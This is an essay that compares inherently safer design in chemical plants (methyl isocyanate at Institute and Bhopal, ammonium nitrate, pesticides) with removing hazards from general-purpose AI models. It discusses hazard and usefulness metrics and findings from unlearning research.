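# Process hazards and product hazards: which dangers of general-purpose AI can be separated from its usefulness

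## What inherently safer design removes from a chemical plant

Inherently safer design is an engineering approach in which designers try to remove or reduce a danger before they consider how to guard against it. It took shape in the chemical industry in the 1970s and deals mostly with plants, meaning the tanks, pipes and reactions that turn raw materials into a product. In many of its best-known successes, designers changed the plant without changing the product.

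That last point makes the approach useful for assessing artificial intelligence. A process hazard comes from how people make, store or operate a product, and the finished product works without it. A product hazard comes from the same property that makes people want the product. The general-purpose AI systems that companies now sell have both kinds of hazard, and the two are harder to tell apart than in a chemical plant, where one can usually point to the tank that holds the dangerous material. Skill at finding software flaws, for instance, helps both engineers who want to repair them and intruders who want to exploit them.

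### Hazard and risk

Engineers use the word "hazard" more narrowly than most people do. *Inherently Safer Design* (Hendershot, 2004) uses the definition from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers' Center for Chemical Process Safety, in which a hazard is "an inherent physical or chemical characteristic" that could harm people, the environment or property. Its examples include the spinning blade of a lawn mower, a cylinder of compressed air and the toxicity of chlorine gas. A hazard in this sense belongs to a material or to the conditions in which people use it, so removing the hazard means changing one or the other. A full tank of chlorine is a hazard even when every valve is shut and nothing has gone wrong.

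AIChE's *CCPS Process Safety Glossary* defines risk as a measure that combines how likely a harm is with how bad it would be. The simplest way to combine them is to multiply. The National Research Council's *The Use and Storage of Methyl Isocyanate (MIC) at Bayer CropScience* (2012), an expert committee's study of a pesticide plant in West Virginia, gives the example of an accident that would do $50 million of damage and has a 3 percent chance of happening each year. Its expected cost is $1.5 million a year, so a change that halves either the damage or the chance is worth up to $750,000 a year to the firm.

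If risk is the chance of an accident multiplied by the damage it would do, a firm can halve the risk of a leak either by storing less of a toxic chemical, so that a leak does half the damage, or by buying an alarm that makes a leak half as likely. But the firm can weigh what is in a tank, while it can only estimate the chance that its safeguards will fail, and for rare accidents that estimate is rough. A smaller stock also limits the worst case, because a unit that holds 300 pounds of a chemical can't release more than that, even if every safeguard fails.

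The argument for removing hazards came from Trevor Kletz, a safety adviser at Imperial Chemical Industries, in a 1977 lecture titled "What you don't have, can't leak". Three years earlier, an explosion at a chemical plant in Flixborough, England, had killed 28 people. The National Research Council recounts that Kletz asked why plants kept such large quantities of flammable and toxic material, and whether they needed to run at such high temperatures and pressures. He wanted companies to try to remove hazards where they could, instead of accepting them and spending heavily on systems to contain them.

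### Four kinds of measure, four strategies

Engineers sort safety measures into four kinds: inherent, passive, active and procedural. *Inherently Safer Design* (Hendershot, 2008), a set of slides for a New Jersey workshop, applies all four to one hazard. A plant conveys a fine polymer powder that a spark can ignite, and in a closed space the explosion can raise the pressure to about 120 pounds per square inch.

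An inherent measure removes the hazard. For example, the plant can handle the polymer as pellets or granules, which do not explode as dust does. A passive measure, such as equipment that can withstand more than 120 pounds per square inch, leaves the hazard in place but contains it without sensors or moving parts. An active measure, such as an explosion suppression system, must detect a problem and respond. Procedural measures depend on people, who must keep the equipment electrically grounded and stray metal out of the powder.

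According to Hendershot, this is usually also the order of reliability. Pellets need no maintenance, but thick steel can corrode, sensors can fail, and a tired worker can forget to connect the grounding cable. The boundaries between the kinds are not sharp. Some engineers would call a reactor inherently safer if its walls can contain a runaway reaction, while others would call it passive because the pressure still builds up inside.

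Kletz's ideas about inherently safer design are now grouped into four strategies, though he used other names for some of them, such as "intensification" for the first.

- To minimize is to keep less of the dangerous material on hand, as when a maker of TNT replaces batch reactors that hold thousands of gallons with continuous ones that hold a few.
- To substitute is to use a less dangerous material or reaction: most makers of acrylate esters have given up a process that needed acetylene, carbon monoxide and nickel carbonyl for one that starts from propylene.
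- To moderate is to use the material in a milder form or under milder conditions, and in one plant the use of ammonia dissolved in water, in place of pure ammonia, shortened the reach of a dangerous cloud by a factor of up to ten.
- To simplify is to take out complexity that invites mistakes or breakdowns, for instance by letting a liquid run downhill so that the plant needs no pump.

The TNT example comes from *Definition for Inherently Safer Technology in Production, Transportation, Storage, and Use* (2010), which the Center for Chemical Process Safety wrote for the US Department of Homeland Security. The Center distinguishes first-order changes, which eliminate a particular hazard, from second-order changes, which use the design of the equipment itself to make the hazard smaller or an accident less likely. Small TNT reactors are a second-order change, and they show a limit of the method,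 because the TNT they produce is as explosive as TNT from a large reactor.

### One insecticide, two routes

Carbaryl is an insecticide used on farms and around homes against beetles, fleas, ticks, moths and other pests. Union Carbide brought it to market in 1958 under the name Sevin, and the first shipment left the company's plant at Institute, West Virginia, in January 1961. The National Research Council reconstructed how the company and its successors made carbaryl, partly from internal papers that ranged from typed analyses to undated handwritten notes. The record has gaps, but carbaryl is still an unusually clear example of a product that stayed the same while the process for making it changed.

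Union Carbide used two routes to make carbaryl, both starting from 1-naphthol, phosgene and methylamine. The order in which these react determines which intermediate the plant produces. In the original route, phosgene reacts first with 1-naphthol to form a chloroformate, which then reacts with methylamine to give carbaryl. In the later route, phosgene reacts first with methylamine to form methyl isocyanate (MIC), which then reacts with 1-naphthol to give carbaryl.

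The chloroformate and the MIC are both intermediates, substances that a manufacturer makes in one step and uses up in a later one. Farmers who bought carbaryl had no use for MIC. Fire Engineering's *Methyl Isocyanate*, a data sheet for firefighters, describes MIC as a highly toxic, flammable and corrosive liquid that reacts with water and boils at 102.4°F (39°C), just above body temperature.

Union Carbide switched carbaryl to the MIC route in 1978. The company said the new route gave better yields, less waste, and fewer and milder corrosion problems. According to one internal report, the yield rose from 86 to 92 percent of what the 1-naphthol could in theory produce. The clean air and clean water laws of the 1970s also encouraged the switch by putting pressure on companies with heavily polluting processes. Carbaryl soon became the largest consumer of MIC at Institute.

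The National Research Council observes that, judged only by its use of MIC, this change was a step in the "wrong" direction, but it does not call the change a mistake. The old route's pollution also did harm, so the total risk from making carbaryl may well have gone down, depending on how much harm that pollution did and how likely and severe a release of MIC would be.

Union Carbide had also built a MIC unit at Bhopal, in India, where a large release of the chemical on December 3, 1984, killed more than 3,000 people immediately. The disaster exposed a weakness in the usual way of estimating how much protection several safeguards give together. If a plant has three layers of protection that fail independently, each with a 1-in-10,000 chance of failing, the chance that all three fail together is one in a trillion. The National Research Council notes that the failures at Bhopal were correlated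 across the layers, which made the true risk far higher than such a calculation would suggest. The safety of a plant that holds very little MIC depends much less on getting that calculation right.

### What stood in the tanks

The Institute plant stored large amounts of MIC because of scheduling, not because of anything about carbaryl itself. MIC production ran best with few interruptions, but the units that used the MIC ran on different schedules. Carbaryl production needed MIC for only four or five months of the year, and during those months the reactor ran for 12 days at a time, then stopped for three while workers dissolved the solids that had built up in it. Over the years, the plant's MIC consumption varied between 5,000 and 100,000 pounds a day, and the tanks buffered the difference between production and consumption.

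In 2008 the plant stored up to 200,000 pounds of MIC, about ten days of normal production according to the National Research Council. Rhône-Poulenc, which bought Union Carbide's agricultural business in 1986, had earlier calculated that if one full underground tank released its 253,600 pounds into the air, an hour's exposure could threaten life as far as nine miles away.

The same company had looked for a way to eliminate most of its MIC stock. Under a process from the European firm Enichem, the plant would make and store a different compound, send it to each pesticide unit, and break it down into MIC there. In December 1989 Rhône-Poulenc expected that the carbaryl unit would hold 300 pounds of MIC, while the units for two related insecticides, methomyl and aldicarb, would hold 150 pounds and 50 to 300 pounds respectively. The total would be at most 750 pounds, less than half of one percent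 of what the tanks could still hold in 2008.

Rhône-Poulenc designed such a plant in December 1991 but never built it. Each of the four MIC generators would have held little, but having four would have created four times as many places for an accident to happen. The company judged that the complications outweighed the gain.

DuPont did build something similar. It made methomyl at La Porte, Texas, from MIC that it bought from Institute, until transport restrictions after Bhopal cut off the supply. By June 1985 it had developed its own process, which used no phosgene. The process turned methylamine and carbon monoxide into another intermediate, then oxidized that to give MIC vapor and water. Because MIC reacts with water, the plant had to feed the vapor into the methomyl reaction almost as soon as it formed. The plant stored no MIC and had only a few pounds in the process at any moment. The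 quantities in the following table all come from the National Research Council.

| Arrangement | MIC on hand |
|---|---|
| Carbaryl by the original route, until 1977 | none for carbaryl |
| Institute at its peak | about 1,000,000 pounds |
| Institute in 2008 | up to 200,000 pounds |
| Bayer's plan for Institute, 2009 | up to 40,000 pounds |
| MIC generators at each unit, studied in 1989 | 50 to 300 pounds per unit |
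| DuPont at La Porte, after 1985 | a few pounds |

DuPont still made and needed MIC, so in the Center's terms this was a second-order change. The original route to carbaryl involved no MIC.

### Safer with respect to what

The original route, which the company abandoned for the sake of yield, was also dangerous because it used phosgene, a very toxic gas, just as the MIC route did. Rhône-Poulenc's worst-case scenarios for Institute included phosgene alongside MIC and chlorine. Going back to the original route would have removed MIC from carbaryl production but not phosgene.

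The National Research Council records that none of the intermediates for the original route came from Institute, so the step that used phosgene must have taken place at another site. People living beside the Institute plant had reason to prefer the old arrangement, but the neighbors of the other site may have disagreed.

Under the Center for Chemical Process Safety's definition, a technology can be called inherently safer only in comparison with another technology, and only after the hazard, the location and the people it might affect have been named. The Center gives the example of a plant that can receive ten tons of toxic gas in ten one-ton cylinders or in a single ten-ton truckload. People who live several miles away are safer with the cylinders, because the largest possible release is smaller. For the workers, the truck is safer, because gas can escape each time they connect or disconnect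 a container, and the cylinders require them to do so ten times as often.

Reducing a stock involves a similar tradeoff. With less MIC in reserve, the units at Institute would have had to stop and start more often, and accidents are most likely during startup and shutdown. In August 2008, an explosion during the startup of the methomyl unit killed two workers. The explosion was near an above-ground tank that normally held about 37,000 pounds of MIC and was shielded by a blast blanket, a passive measure.

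Bayer, the owner by then, announced the following year that it would close that part of the site and cut the maximum stock of MIC to 40,000 pounds. The committee found no specific analysis behind that figure, such as a comparison of the danger of a fuller tank with the danger of more frequent startups. The figure may still have been right, but the lack of analysis suggests that even a large and sensible reduction can rest on guesswork about the risks it increases.

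### The same carbaryl either way

Whichever route the plant used, it produced carbaryl, which killed the same insects and had the same drawbacks. In tests that the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) relied on, an oral dose of about 307 milligrams per kilogram of body weight killed half of the rats, which counts as moderately toxic. Carbaryl also harms aquatic life. Redesigning the plant at Institute could not have changed these hazards, because they are properties of the molecule. The stock of MIC was a process hazard, because a manufacturer could shrink it a hundredfold, or choose a route without it, and still sell the same insecticide.

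Pesticide made with MIC from a different process is not quite the same, because the MIC contains different trace impurities. Bayer told the committee that a new process would require the EPA to review and reapprove the pesticide. Purity also mattered commercially, especially for aldicarb, which its makers bound to gypsum particles. Impure MIC could spoil the coating, making the product clump in farmers' equipment or give off more dust.

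Practical obstacles help to explain why a hazard that was easy to remove in principle remained. Bayer said that 29 routes to MIC were known and that it had looked closely at four alternatives to its own. All four required new equipment, further research and a fresh registration, which the existing process did not. The products were also near the end of their commercial lives, and regulators and manufacturers withdrew several of them in these years. That left little time to earn back the cost of a new process.

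DuPont had a much stronger reason to change because it was cut off from its supplier. The Center for Chemical Process Safety says the best chances for inherently safer design come early, before an industry has grown around a technology and companies have invested heavily in plants and equipment. By the time Bayer compared its options, MIC production at Institute was more than forty years old.

### Models, training, tools and agents

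A general-purpose AI model is one that a developer trains for a wide range of tasks without listing them in advance. The model is a very large set of numbers, and training sets their values. In the main stage, a computer runs the model over enormous quantities of text, and often images, compares its predictions of what comes next with what actually comes next, and adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the error. Knowledge of grammar, chemistry and tax law ends up in the numbers because it improves the predictions, without anyone entering it by hand. Fine-tuning is further training, usually on far less material, that the developer uses to shape the finished model's behavior, for example so that it answers a question instead of merely continuing it, or declines certain requests.

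On its own, a language model turns text into more text. Tools are programs that let it do more, such as search the web, work with files, use an email account or run code in a terminal. The model produces a request, ordinary software carries it out, and the result goes back to the model as input. An agent is a model that uses tools to pursue a task over many steps. If a programmer gives it a fault to repair, it may read the files, change a line, run the tests and try something else when they fail. The model's weights store what it learned in training, so removing any of that requires training it differently or altering it afterwards. The agent's reach also depends on which files, networks and accounts somebody connects to it, and that person can connect fewer of them without changing the model.

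## When the dangerous property is the product

The owners of the Institute plant could have given up most of their MIC and still sold the same carbaryl. Refiners have no such option with gasoline, because the flammability that makes it dangerous when spilled also makes it work as a fuel. Hendershot (AIChE, 2012) finds it difficult to imagine a way of making gasoline that would eliminate the fire hazard. A refinery can keep smaller stocks and use safer equipment, but the gasoline it ships to filling stations is still flammable.

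Flammability is therefore a product hazard of gasoline, and a substitute may not help much. In the university lecture slides *Inherent Safety and Inherently Safer Reactions*, Citterio points out that any replacement must also store a lot of energy in a small space, which tends to be dangerous whatever holds the energy.

Only some of chlorine's danger can be separated from its usefulness. Swimming pools and waterworks use it because it kills microbes, and it harms people for much the same reason, since it reacts readily with living tissue. But it doesn't have to be delivered as a pressurized gas. Hendershot notes that a municipal pool can use a solid chlorinating agent instead of gas cylinders. NSPE's *How to Make Process Plants Inherently Safer*, an article from a US engineers' society, gives bleach as another possible replacement for liquefied chlorine, though the customer may need more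 truckloads. The solid and the bleach still kill microbes and can still hurt anyone who swallows them, but they remove the risk of a burst cylinder sending a toxic cloud over the neighborhood.

Less of the danger can be removed from TNT. Small reactors make the factory safer, but customers buy TNT because it explodes, so TNT that could not explode would be useless to them.

Whether a hazard belongs to the process or the product also depends on whose product is meant. MIC was a process hazard in making carbaryl, but it was the product when the Institute plant sold it to DuPont, which wanted it because it reacts readily.

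### Does inherently safer design leave products alone?

Engineers define inherently safer design to include what happens after a product leaves the factory. The definition from the Center for Chemical Process Safety covers manufacture, transport, storage, use and disposal, and the Department of Homeland Security had asked for a definition that included product hazards as well as process hazards. The Center uses a product to illustrate a first-order change, which eliminates a hazard completely. Painting a room with water-based paint instead of solvent-based paint avoids both the fire hazard and the solvent fumes.

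An older case is dynamite, which Alfred Nobel invented in 1867. It is nitroglycerine soaked into an inert material, which made it safer to handle than the liquid. Refrigerators are another case. According to Hendershot, early ones ran on ammonia, which is toxic and flammable, light hydrocarbons, which are flammable, or sulfur dioxide, which is toxic and corrosive. In the 1930s manufacturers introduced chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) to get rid of all these hazards, but CFCs turned out to damage the environment, and governments began to phase them out. One replacement is isobutane, which is also flammable, but designers have built home refrigerators that need as little as 120 grams of it.

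The method can change products, and the best evidence of how often engineers use it that way comes from inside a company. *Incorporating Inherently Safer Technology into a Corporate Risk Management Program* (Downes, Prior and colleagues, 2020) describes what happened when the chemicals business of Honeywell, a large US manufacturer, tried to make inherently safer design routine. The company began with a long checklist, based partly on documents from the Center for Chemical Process Safety, and gave it to the teams that reviewed the hazards of new and existing plants. The first question was whether the hazardous product or process was necessary. According to the paper, it would have been difficult to answer no at the project design stage.

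By the time a team is designing a plant, the company has already decided to sell the product, and the team's job is to work out how to make it. In response, Honeywell now asks research chemists to consider substitution while they are still choosing the chemistry, and asks the engineers who come later narrower questions about equipment. This suggests that the question about substitution was reasonable but was asked too late for people to act on it.

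Yet even the earlier reviews seem to have changed processes much more than products. Downes and colleagues report that researchers found a catalyst that gave the same yield at a considerably lower temperature, and another team cut a process temperature by 60 percent without losing yield. Designers moved a heater inside a distillation column, which eliminated a large, hot, high-pressure pipe that had contributed much of the plant's risk. In 2019 Honeywell's teams identified more than 100 such options across about 20 projects. None of the paper's examples is a product that the company dropped or reformulated for safety.

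The standard checklist, AIChE's *Inherently Safer Design Alternatives* (2019), has the same emphasis. It opens with the same question about whether the process or product is necessary, and a later item covers less hazardous solvents in the final product. Nearly all of the other forty or so numbered items concern raw materials, stocks, temperatures, pipes, valves, control panels and the location of the plant.

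In practice, chemical engineers mostly use inherently safer design to change the process, because they work for companies that have already chosen their products. The method also allows changing the product itself, and paint, dynamite and refrigerants are all examples.

### Why the paint could change and TNT could not

People buy paint for its color and the film it leaves on the wall. The solvent, which was the fire hazard, keeps the paint liquid until it is applied and then evaporates. Water can do the same job, so buyers would not miss the solvent.

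Because latex paint is less toxic than solvent-based paint, microorganisms can grow in it, which can ruin the paint and may also harm the people who use it. Manufacturers therefore add a biocide. Hendershot classes the biocide as a procedural safeguard, since it works only if the manufacturer remembers to put it in. The old solvent had apparently also acted as a preservative, a benefit that a company may discover only after removing the hazard.

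Dynamite falls between paint and TNT. Miners wanted nitroglycerine to explode when they set it off but not when somebody dropped it, so Nobel could reduce the risk of accidents and still give them a working explosive. Blasting has since moved further in that direction. *Reducing Risks Associated with Ammonium Nitrate*, from GICHD, a Geneva center that works on explosive hazards, says that explosives based on ammonium nitrate have largely displaced dynamite and similar products. According to the National Research Council's *Rendering Explosive Materials Inert* (1998), ammonium nitrate that mining companies bought for blasting made up nearly two-thirds of the 5.1 billion pounds of explosives on the US market in 1995. All of these products can still kill people because they have to be powerful enough to break rock.

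How much of a hazard a designer can remove also depends on how one describes what the buyer wants. A mine operator who insists on an explosive can't have a harmless one. But if the operator wants broken rock and would accept a machine that cuts it, the explosive is only one way to do the job, and the hazard looks more like a process hazard. That is why the first question on Honeywell's list matters. The people who can answer it are usually those who decide what to sell or buy, and they may never see a safety checklist.

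### Harmful traces in a useful product

Some hazards reach customers inside the product without benefiting them. The herbicide 2,4,5-T is the classic example. It contained traces of a dioxin, a highly toxic by-product of making trichlorophenol, the herbicide's raw material. The dioxin played no part in killing weeds. Trichlorophenol and dioxin were also involved in the accident at Seveso, Italy, in July 1976, when about three tons of material escaped from a plant. Citterio lists about 37,000 people exposed and no direct casualties.

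The dioxin in 2,4,5-T was an impurity hazard, meaning one that is present in the finished product but contributes nothing to its function. Like the MIC at Institute, it came from the manufacturing process, but it stayed in the herbicide and reached the people who sprayed it and whatever they sprayed it on. A manufacturer that prevented the dioxin from forming, or removed it afterwards, would still have had a working herbicide, along with any hazards of 2,4,5-T itself.

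The solvent in paint was not an impurity in this sense, since painters could not have spread the older paints without it. Removing it meant finding a substitute. An impurity needs no substitute, so the manufacturer's main difficulty is the cost of a cleaner process.

### Ammonium nitrate, which feeds crops and explodes

Ammonium nitrate is harder to make safe than paint. Farmers buy it for its nitrogen and don't need it to explode, but the nitrate that feeds the crop also supplies oxygen, so the fertilizer can keep a fire going even without air. By the late 1950s manufacturers were making one grade for farms and another for blasting, with differently structured grains. But the National Research Council notes that the two grades have the same chemical composition and that both can explode.

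Accidents with ammonium nitrate have been frequent and sometimes enormous. An explosion at Oppau, in Germany, killed more than 500 people in 1921, one at Toulouse killed 31 in 2001, and another devastated Beirut in August 2020. *Explosions of ammonium nitrate fertilizer in storage or transportation are preventable accidents* (2016), a review of such accidents, says that people treated almost every one as a great surprise. Investigators looked for a unique cause instead of asking what the accidents had in common. Bombers have used the fertilizer too, most notoriously in Oklahoma City in 1995.

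After that attack, a National Research Council committee looked for a way to make the fertilizer inert, meaning unable to explode. Ideally, the treatment would be hard to undo and would not wear off with time. Farmers would get equally good fertilizer at no extra cost, and the additive would not create a new hazard for workers or the environment. Despite decades of research, the committee knew of no practical method for fertilizer in bulk.

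Northern Ireland had already tried dilution. From 1972, its regulations limited fertilizer to 79 percent ammonium nitrate, and manufacturers made up most of the rest with limestone or chalk. Bombers soon used the diluted fertilizer to devastating effect in Northern Ireland and London. The committee judged that the limit made such bombs somewhat harder to make but did not prevent them. In the early 1980s, Northern Ireland set up its own committee to look for a replacement fertilizer, but it had not found an acceptable one by 1998.

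When a manufacturer replaces the solvent in paint with water, house painters do not try to put the solvent back. But some fertilizer buyers in Northern Ireland wanted the property that the regulations were meant to weaken, and they worked to recover it, so a change that would have been adequate against accidents did not protect against these buyers.

Later attempts changed the chemistry more thoroughly. Honeywell developed a fertilizer called Sulf-N 26 by fusing ammonium nitrate with ammonium sulfate. In December 2011, it announced an agreement with the J.R. Simplot Company to build a plant for it in California, and claimed that the fertilizer had all the agricultural benefits of ordinary nitrate fertilizers with "significantly lower explosive potential" (Honeywell, 2011). The manufacturer's claim deserves some caution because the material that exploded at Oppau also combined ammonium sulfate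 and ammonium nitrate, although Honeywell says its process makes something entirely new.

Sulf-N 26 also has a cost for farmers. It is 26 percent nitrogen by weight, compared with 35 percent for pure ammonium nitrate, so a field needs about a third more of it for the same nitrogen. Its sulfur is also a plant nutrient, which partly offsets this. Scientific American's *A Fertilizer Good for Only Growing Things, Not Destroying Them* reported that Honeywell would charge a premium per ton of nitrogen and did not expect to replace all ammonium nitrate any time soon.

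Engineers at Sandia National Laboratories, a US government laboratory, found that a mixture of ammonium nitrate and iron sulfate still helped plants grow but would not detonate. According to *Fertilizer that fizzles in a homemade bomb could save lives* (2013), the laboratory chose not to patent the formula and made it freely available, which was meant to remove at least the cost of a license. The difficulty with both products is that the farmer bears the cost and inconvenience of switching, while most of the benefit goes to strangers.

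*Ammonium nitrate*, an overview from CAS, the American Chemical Society's chemical information service, surveys the processes, additives and alternative fertilizers people have tested and concludes that "no perfect solution exists".

### Controlling what redesign leaves behind

When a product hazard remains, a government can limit the product's concentration, restrict who may buy it and how they may use it, or ban it. Limiting the concentration reduces the hazard somewhat. Restrictions on buyers and uses leave the hazard unchanged but aim to reduce the risk by keeping the product away from people who would misuse it and places where it would do the most harm.

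Northern Ireland's 79 percent rule limited concentration. South Africa instead classified the porous form of ammonium nitrate as an explosive, which made it too expensive to use as fertilizer. Farmers there switched to a version containing limestone, which the rules did not cover.

CISA's *Ammonium Nitrate Security Program* describes a proposed US licensing scheme for buyers. Sellers could sell only to people who held a registration number or were acting for someone who did, and would have to keep records of every transaction for two years. The fertilizer itself would not change, and the protection would depend on sellers checking documents. Some AI developers also control who gets access, by giving only vetted users a less restricted model.

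Bans have limits as well. Ammonium nitrate fertilizer was illegal in Afghanistan in 2013, but it was still the raw ingredient in most of the homemade bombs there. A government can stop its own shops from selling a product more easily than it can stop people from smuggling it in.

### Carbofuran and aldicarb

Pesticide regulators have more power over products, because nobody may sell a pesticide in the United States without a registration. Carbofuran and aldicarb, two insecticides that came from Institute, show what regulators can do with that power. Like carbaryl, they are carbamates, which kill insects by disabling an enzyme that their nerves need. Birds and people need the same enzyme, so the danger to them was a product hazard.

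In 2006 the EPA decided that no use of the insecticide carbofuran met the legal standard. CropWatch's *Many Carbofuran Uses Canceled*, from the University of Nebraska, reports that the agency found considerable risks to children from food and drinking water, to the people who applied the insecticide, and to birds in the fields. The agency had considered milder measures and concluded that only canceling every use would reduce the risks enough. FMC, the manufacturer, voluntarily gave up 22 uses. Then, in May 2009, EPA's *Carbofuran; Final Tolerance Revocations* withdrew all of the tolerances for carbofuran, the legal limits on its residue in food.

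Aldicarb is a less clear-cut case. In 2010 the EPA said it no longer met food safety standards and might pose unacceptable dietary risks, especially to infants and young children. Under an agreement with the agency, Bayer first ended its use on citrus and potatoes. Agri-Pulse (2021), a farm news service, reports that the EPA was willing to allow continued use on some other crops with precautions, but Bayer decided to cancel all uses.

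Aldicarb returned almost at once. Another company, AgLogic, applied to register it, and in 2011 the EPA approved it for various uses, but not for citrus, according to the National Agricultural Law Center's *Court Sets Aside Pesticide Registration for ESA Violations*. Florida approved AgLogic's product for cotton and peanuts in 2017.

Citrus growers also wanted aldicarb, because an insect was spreading citrus greening, a disease that by then affected 90 percent of Florida's citrus acreage, according to EPA (2021). In January 2021 the agency approved aldicarb for oranges and grapefruit. CBS News reported that the approval limited treatment to 100,000 acres in Florida and required monitoring of drinking-water wells near the treated sites. These conditions would have limited how many people were exposed to aldicarb, but the chemical was still as toxic as it had been in 2010.

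Florida refused to allow aldicarb on citrus despite the EPA's approval. Growing Produce's *Return of Aldicarb in Florida Citrus Denied by State Agriculture Department* quotes the state's finding that the application did not meet the requirements of state law, and adds that 125 countries had banned aldicarb and that the World Health Organization places it in its highest hazard class. A federal court then set aside the EPA's approval because the agency had violated the Endangered Species Act. By March 2022, the EPA was working out what to do with existing stocks (EPA, 2022). The ruling applied to citrus and did not affect AgLogic's registration for other crops, which it had held since 2011.

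Withdrawing a pesticide can remove the process hazard along with the product hazard, which restricting its use can't do. A company that stops making aldicarb no longer needs MIC for it. But this benefit lasts only while the product stays off the market. Beyond Pesticides (2021), a campaign group that opposed the insecticide's return to citrus, pointed out that aldicarb's main raw material is still MIC, so a company that brings it back also gives somebody a reason to make MIC again.

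## How to tell whether a hazard can be separated from usefulness

Paint makers could replace a flammable solvent with water, but makers of TNT can't remove its explosive power. Most hazards lie between these extremes, so separability is a matter of degree. To judge a case, one has to look at how a specific change affects both the danger and the usefulness.

Many early airships, for example, floated on hydrogen, which burns. Helium doesn't burn and lifts only about 7 percent less, so switching gases removes the gas's fire hazard while giving up little lift. Varshney and Alemzadeh (2016) use the airship in *On the Safety of Machine Learning* to explain inherently safe design, which they describe as excluding a hazard instead of controlling it.

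Three questions cover most of what matters about such a change:

- How much of the hazard does it remove?
- How much usefulness does it cost, and which users bear the cost?
- Does the hazard stay away when somebody cheaply modifies the system?

The answers can change as technology does. Sandia's fertilizer, for instance, came fifteen years after the National Research Council found no practical way to make ammonium nitrate fertilizer inert in bulk.

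### Two shares

To see what a change does to an AI model, researchers can test the model before and after, with one set of questions that stands for the hazard and another that stands for ordinary usefulness. Let H be the hazard score before the change and H′ the score after it, and let U and U′ be the usefulness scores. Then:

Share of hazard removed = (H − H′) / H

Share of usefulness lost = (U − U′) / U

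These shares are introduced here for convenience and are not a standard measure. Calculating them from a multiple-choice test requires first subtracting the score expected from guessing. With four options, a model with no knowledge of the subject scores about 25 percent, so a hazard score of 25 percent means the test detected no hazard.

Suppose a model takes two four-option tests, one for hazard and one for usefulness. A change lowers its hazard score from 60 to 35 percent and its usefulness score from 70 to 69 percent. Random guessing would score about 25 percent on each test, so we subtract 25 points from every score. The hazard score then falls from 35 points to 10, which means the change removed 25/35, or 71 percent, of the hazard. The usefulness score falls from 45 points to 44, a loss of 1/45, or about 2 percent. Someone who forgot to subtract the 25 points would conclude that the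 change had removed only 42 percent of the hazard.

Another invented model has to write out its answers, so it gains nothing by guessing. A change lowers its hazard score from 40 to 20 percent and its usefulness score from 60 to 36 percent, removing half of the hazard but also 40 percent of the usefulness. The developer has mostly made the model weaker. In the four-option case, the hazard looks largely separable, though that could change if somebody tries to restore it.

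### Why one number is not enough

Dividing the share of hazard removed by the share of usefulness lost hides how large each share is. The ratio is about 32 in the four-option case and 1.25 in the written case, which ranks them correctly. But a change that removed 90 percent of the hazard and 72 percent of the usefulness would also have a ratio of 1.25, and it would leave a nearly harmless model that few people would want. A change that removed 3.2 percent of the hazard and 0.1 percent of the usefulness would also have a ratio of 32, but it would leave almost all of the hazard.

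The ratio is also unstable when the loss of usefulness is small. If the useful score in the four-option case had fallen to 69.5 percent instead of 69, the ratio would have doubled to 64, even though a half-point difference on a test is often noise.

In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) use the term "safety-capabilities ratio", but they advise researchers to measure the effects on safety and on general ability separately. They were mainly worried about methods that raise a safety score by making the whole model more capable. For instance, a model may give more true answers because it knows more, but a more knowledgeable model can also do more harm. The share of usefulness lost, as calculated here, would be negative for such a method, and dividing by a negative number would make the ratio even harder to interpret.

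*Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) proposes a single score that summarizes the tradeoff between what a model forgets and what it retains. The score is useful for ranking many methods, but someone deciding whether to release a model also needs to know how much of the hazard is left.

Most removal methods also have settings that control their strength, so the same method can produce a curve of results, from light removal with little loss of usefulness to heavy removal with a great loss. Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, drew such curves for six small language models trained on English Wikipedia. They chose to remove biology, which made up about 4 percent of the text. The experiment shows what makes a subject easier or harder to separate, although biology was not a hazard.

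They trained one model normally. In the other five, they let biology articles adjust only a small set of the model's numbers, for between a fifth of the training and all of it. This kept biology more separate from everything else. They then applied three methods of unlearning, which means changing a trained model so that it loses chosen knowledge. They stopped once a model did slightly worse on biology than one that had never trained on it, because any further decline would only be general damage.

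At the same level of forgetting, the models with the most distinct biology knowledge lost about a quarter as much other knowledge as the ordinary model under two of the unlearning methods. Under the third, they lost about three-quarters as much, but the error ranges overlapped. The models shared the same data and unlearning methods, so separability seems to depend partly on how a developer trains the model, much as the amount of MIC in a carbaryl plant depended on the order of the reactions. The evidence is limited because the models were tiny by commercial standards and the special training may have changed more than how distinct the biology was.

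### Useful to whom

A small average loss can include a large loss for a few people. If chemists make up 2 percent of a model's users and a change makes the model half as useful to them, the average loss is only 1 percent.

People who work in fields close to the hazard are likely to lose the most from its removal. According to *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (2026), hazardous and harmless scientific tasks share vocabulary and lines of reasoning, so trying to remove one tends to damage the other. In the Wikipedia experiment, unlearning biology damaged knowledge of medicine, chemistry and earth science more than knowledge of more distant subjects. Such a loss would barely lower the score on a general knowledge test, because the test also covers subjects like history and law.

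Kale and Harris (2026), in *ConceptGuard*, measured usefulness on the same subjects as the hazard. They paired 2,583 harmful examples with harmless ones on subjects such as cybersecurity and social engineering (tricking people into giving away information or access). They trained four models on both kinds of example, then tried four unlearning methods to remove what the models had learned from the harmful ones.

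One of their measures is how closely a model's answers match the wording of the answers it learned, on a scale from 0 to 1. On one small model, they combined gradient ascent on the harmful text, which in effect runs training backwards, with ordinary training on the harmless text to protect it. The match on harmful questions fell from 0.68 to 0.12, so by this measure the method removed 82 percent of the hazard. But the match on harmless questions fell from 0.70 to 0.09, a loss of 87 percent.

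Both scores ended up lower than before the model had learned any of the examples, which suggests that the method damaged the model's general ability to answer questions. The measure is crude, since a model that gave a good answer in different words would also lose points. Still, Kale and Harris found strong tradeoffs across all the models and methods. How well a model kept the harmless uses while losing the harmful ones depended more on the subject and the model than on the unlearning method. If that holds up, some hazards are harder to separate than others, whichever method the developer uses.

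Tests can also exaggerate a loss of usefulness. Varshney and Alemzadeh recommend leaving out information that only happens to accompany the right answer in the training data. A model built this way may score lower on data that resemble its training data, but some of the lost accuracy would not have helped anyone outside the test, and the model is less likely to fail when conditions change.

### Whether the hazard comes back

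In Northern Ireland, bombers found ways to use the diluted fertilizer. People with a copy of an AI model's weights may find it easier to restore a removed ability, because they can retrain the model on their own computers without anyone else noticing.

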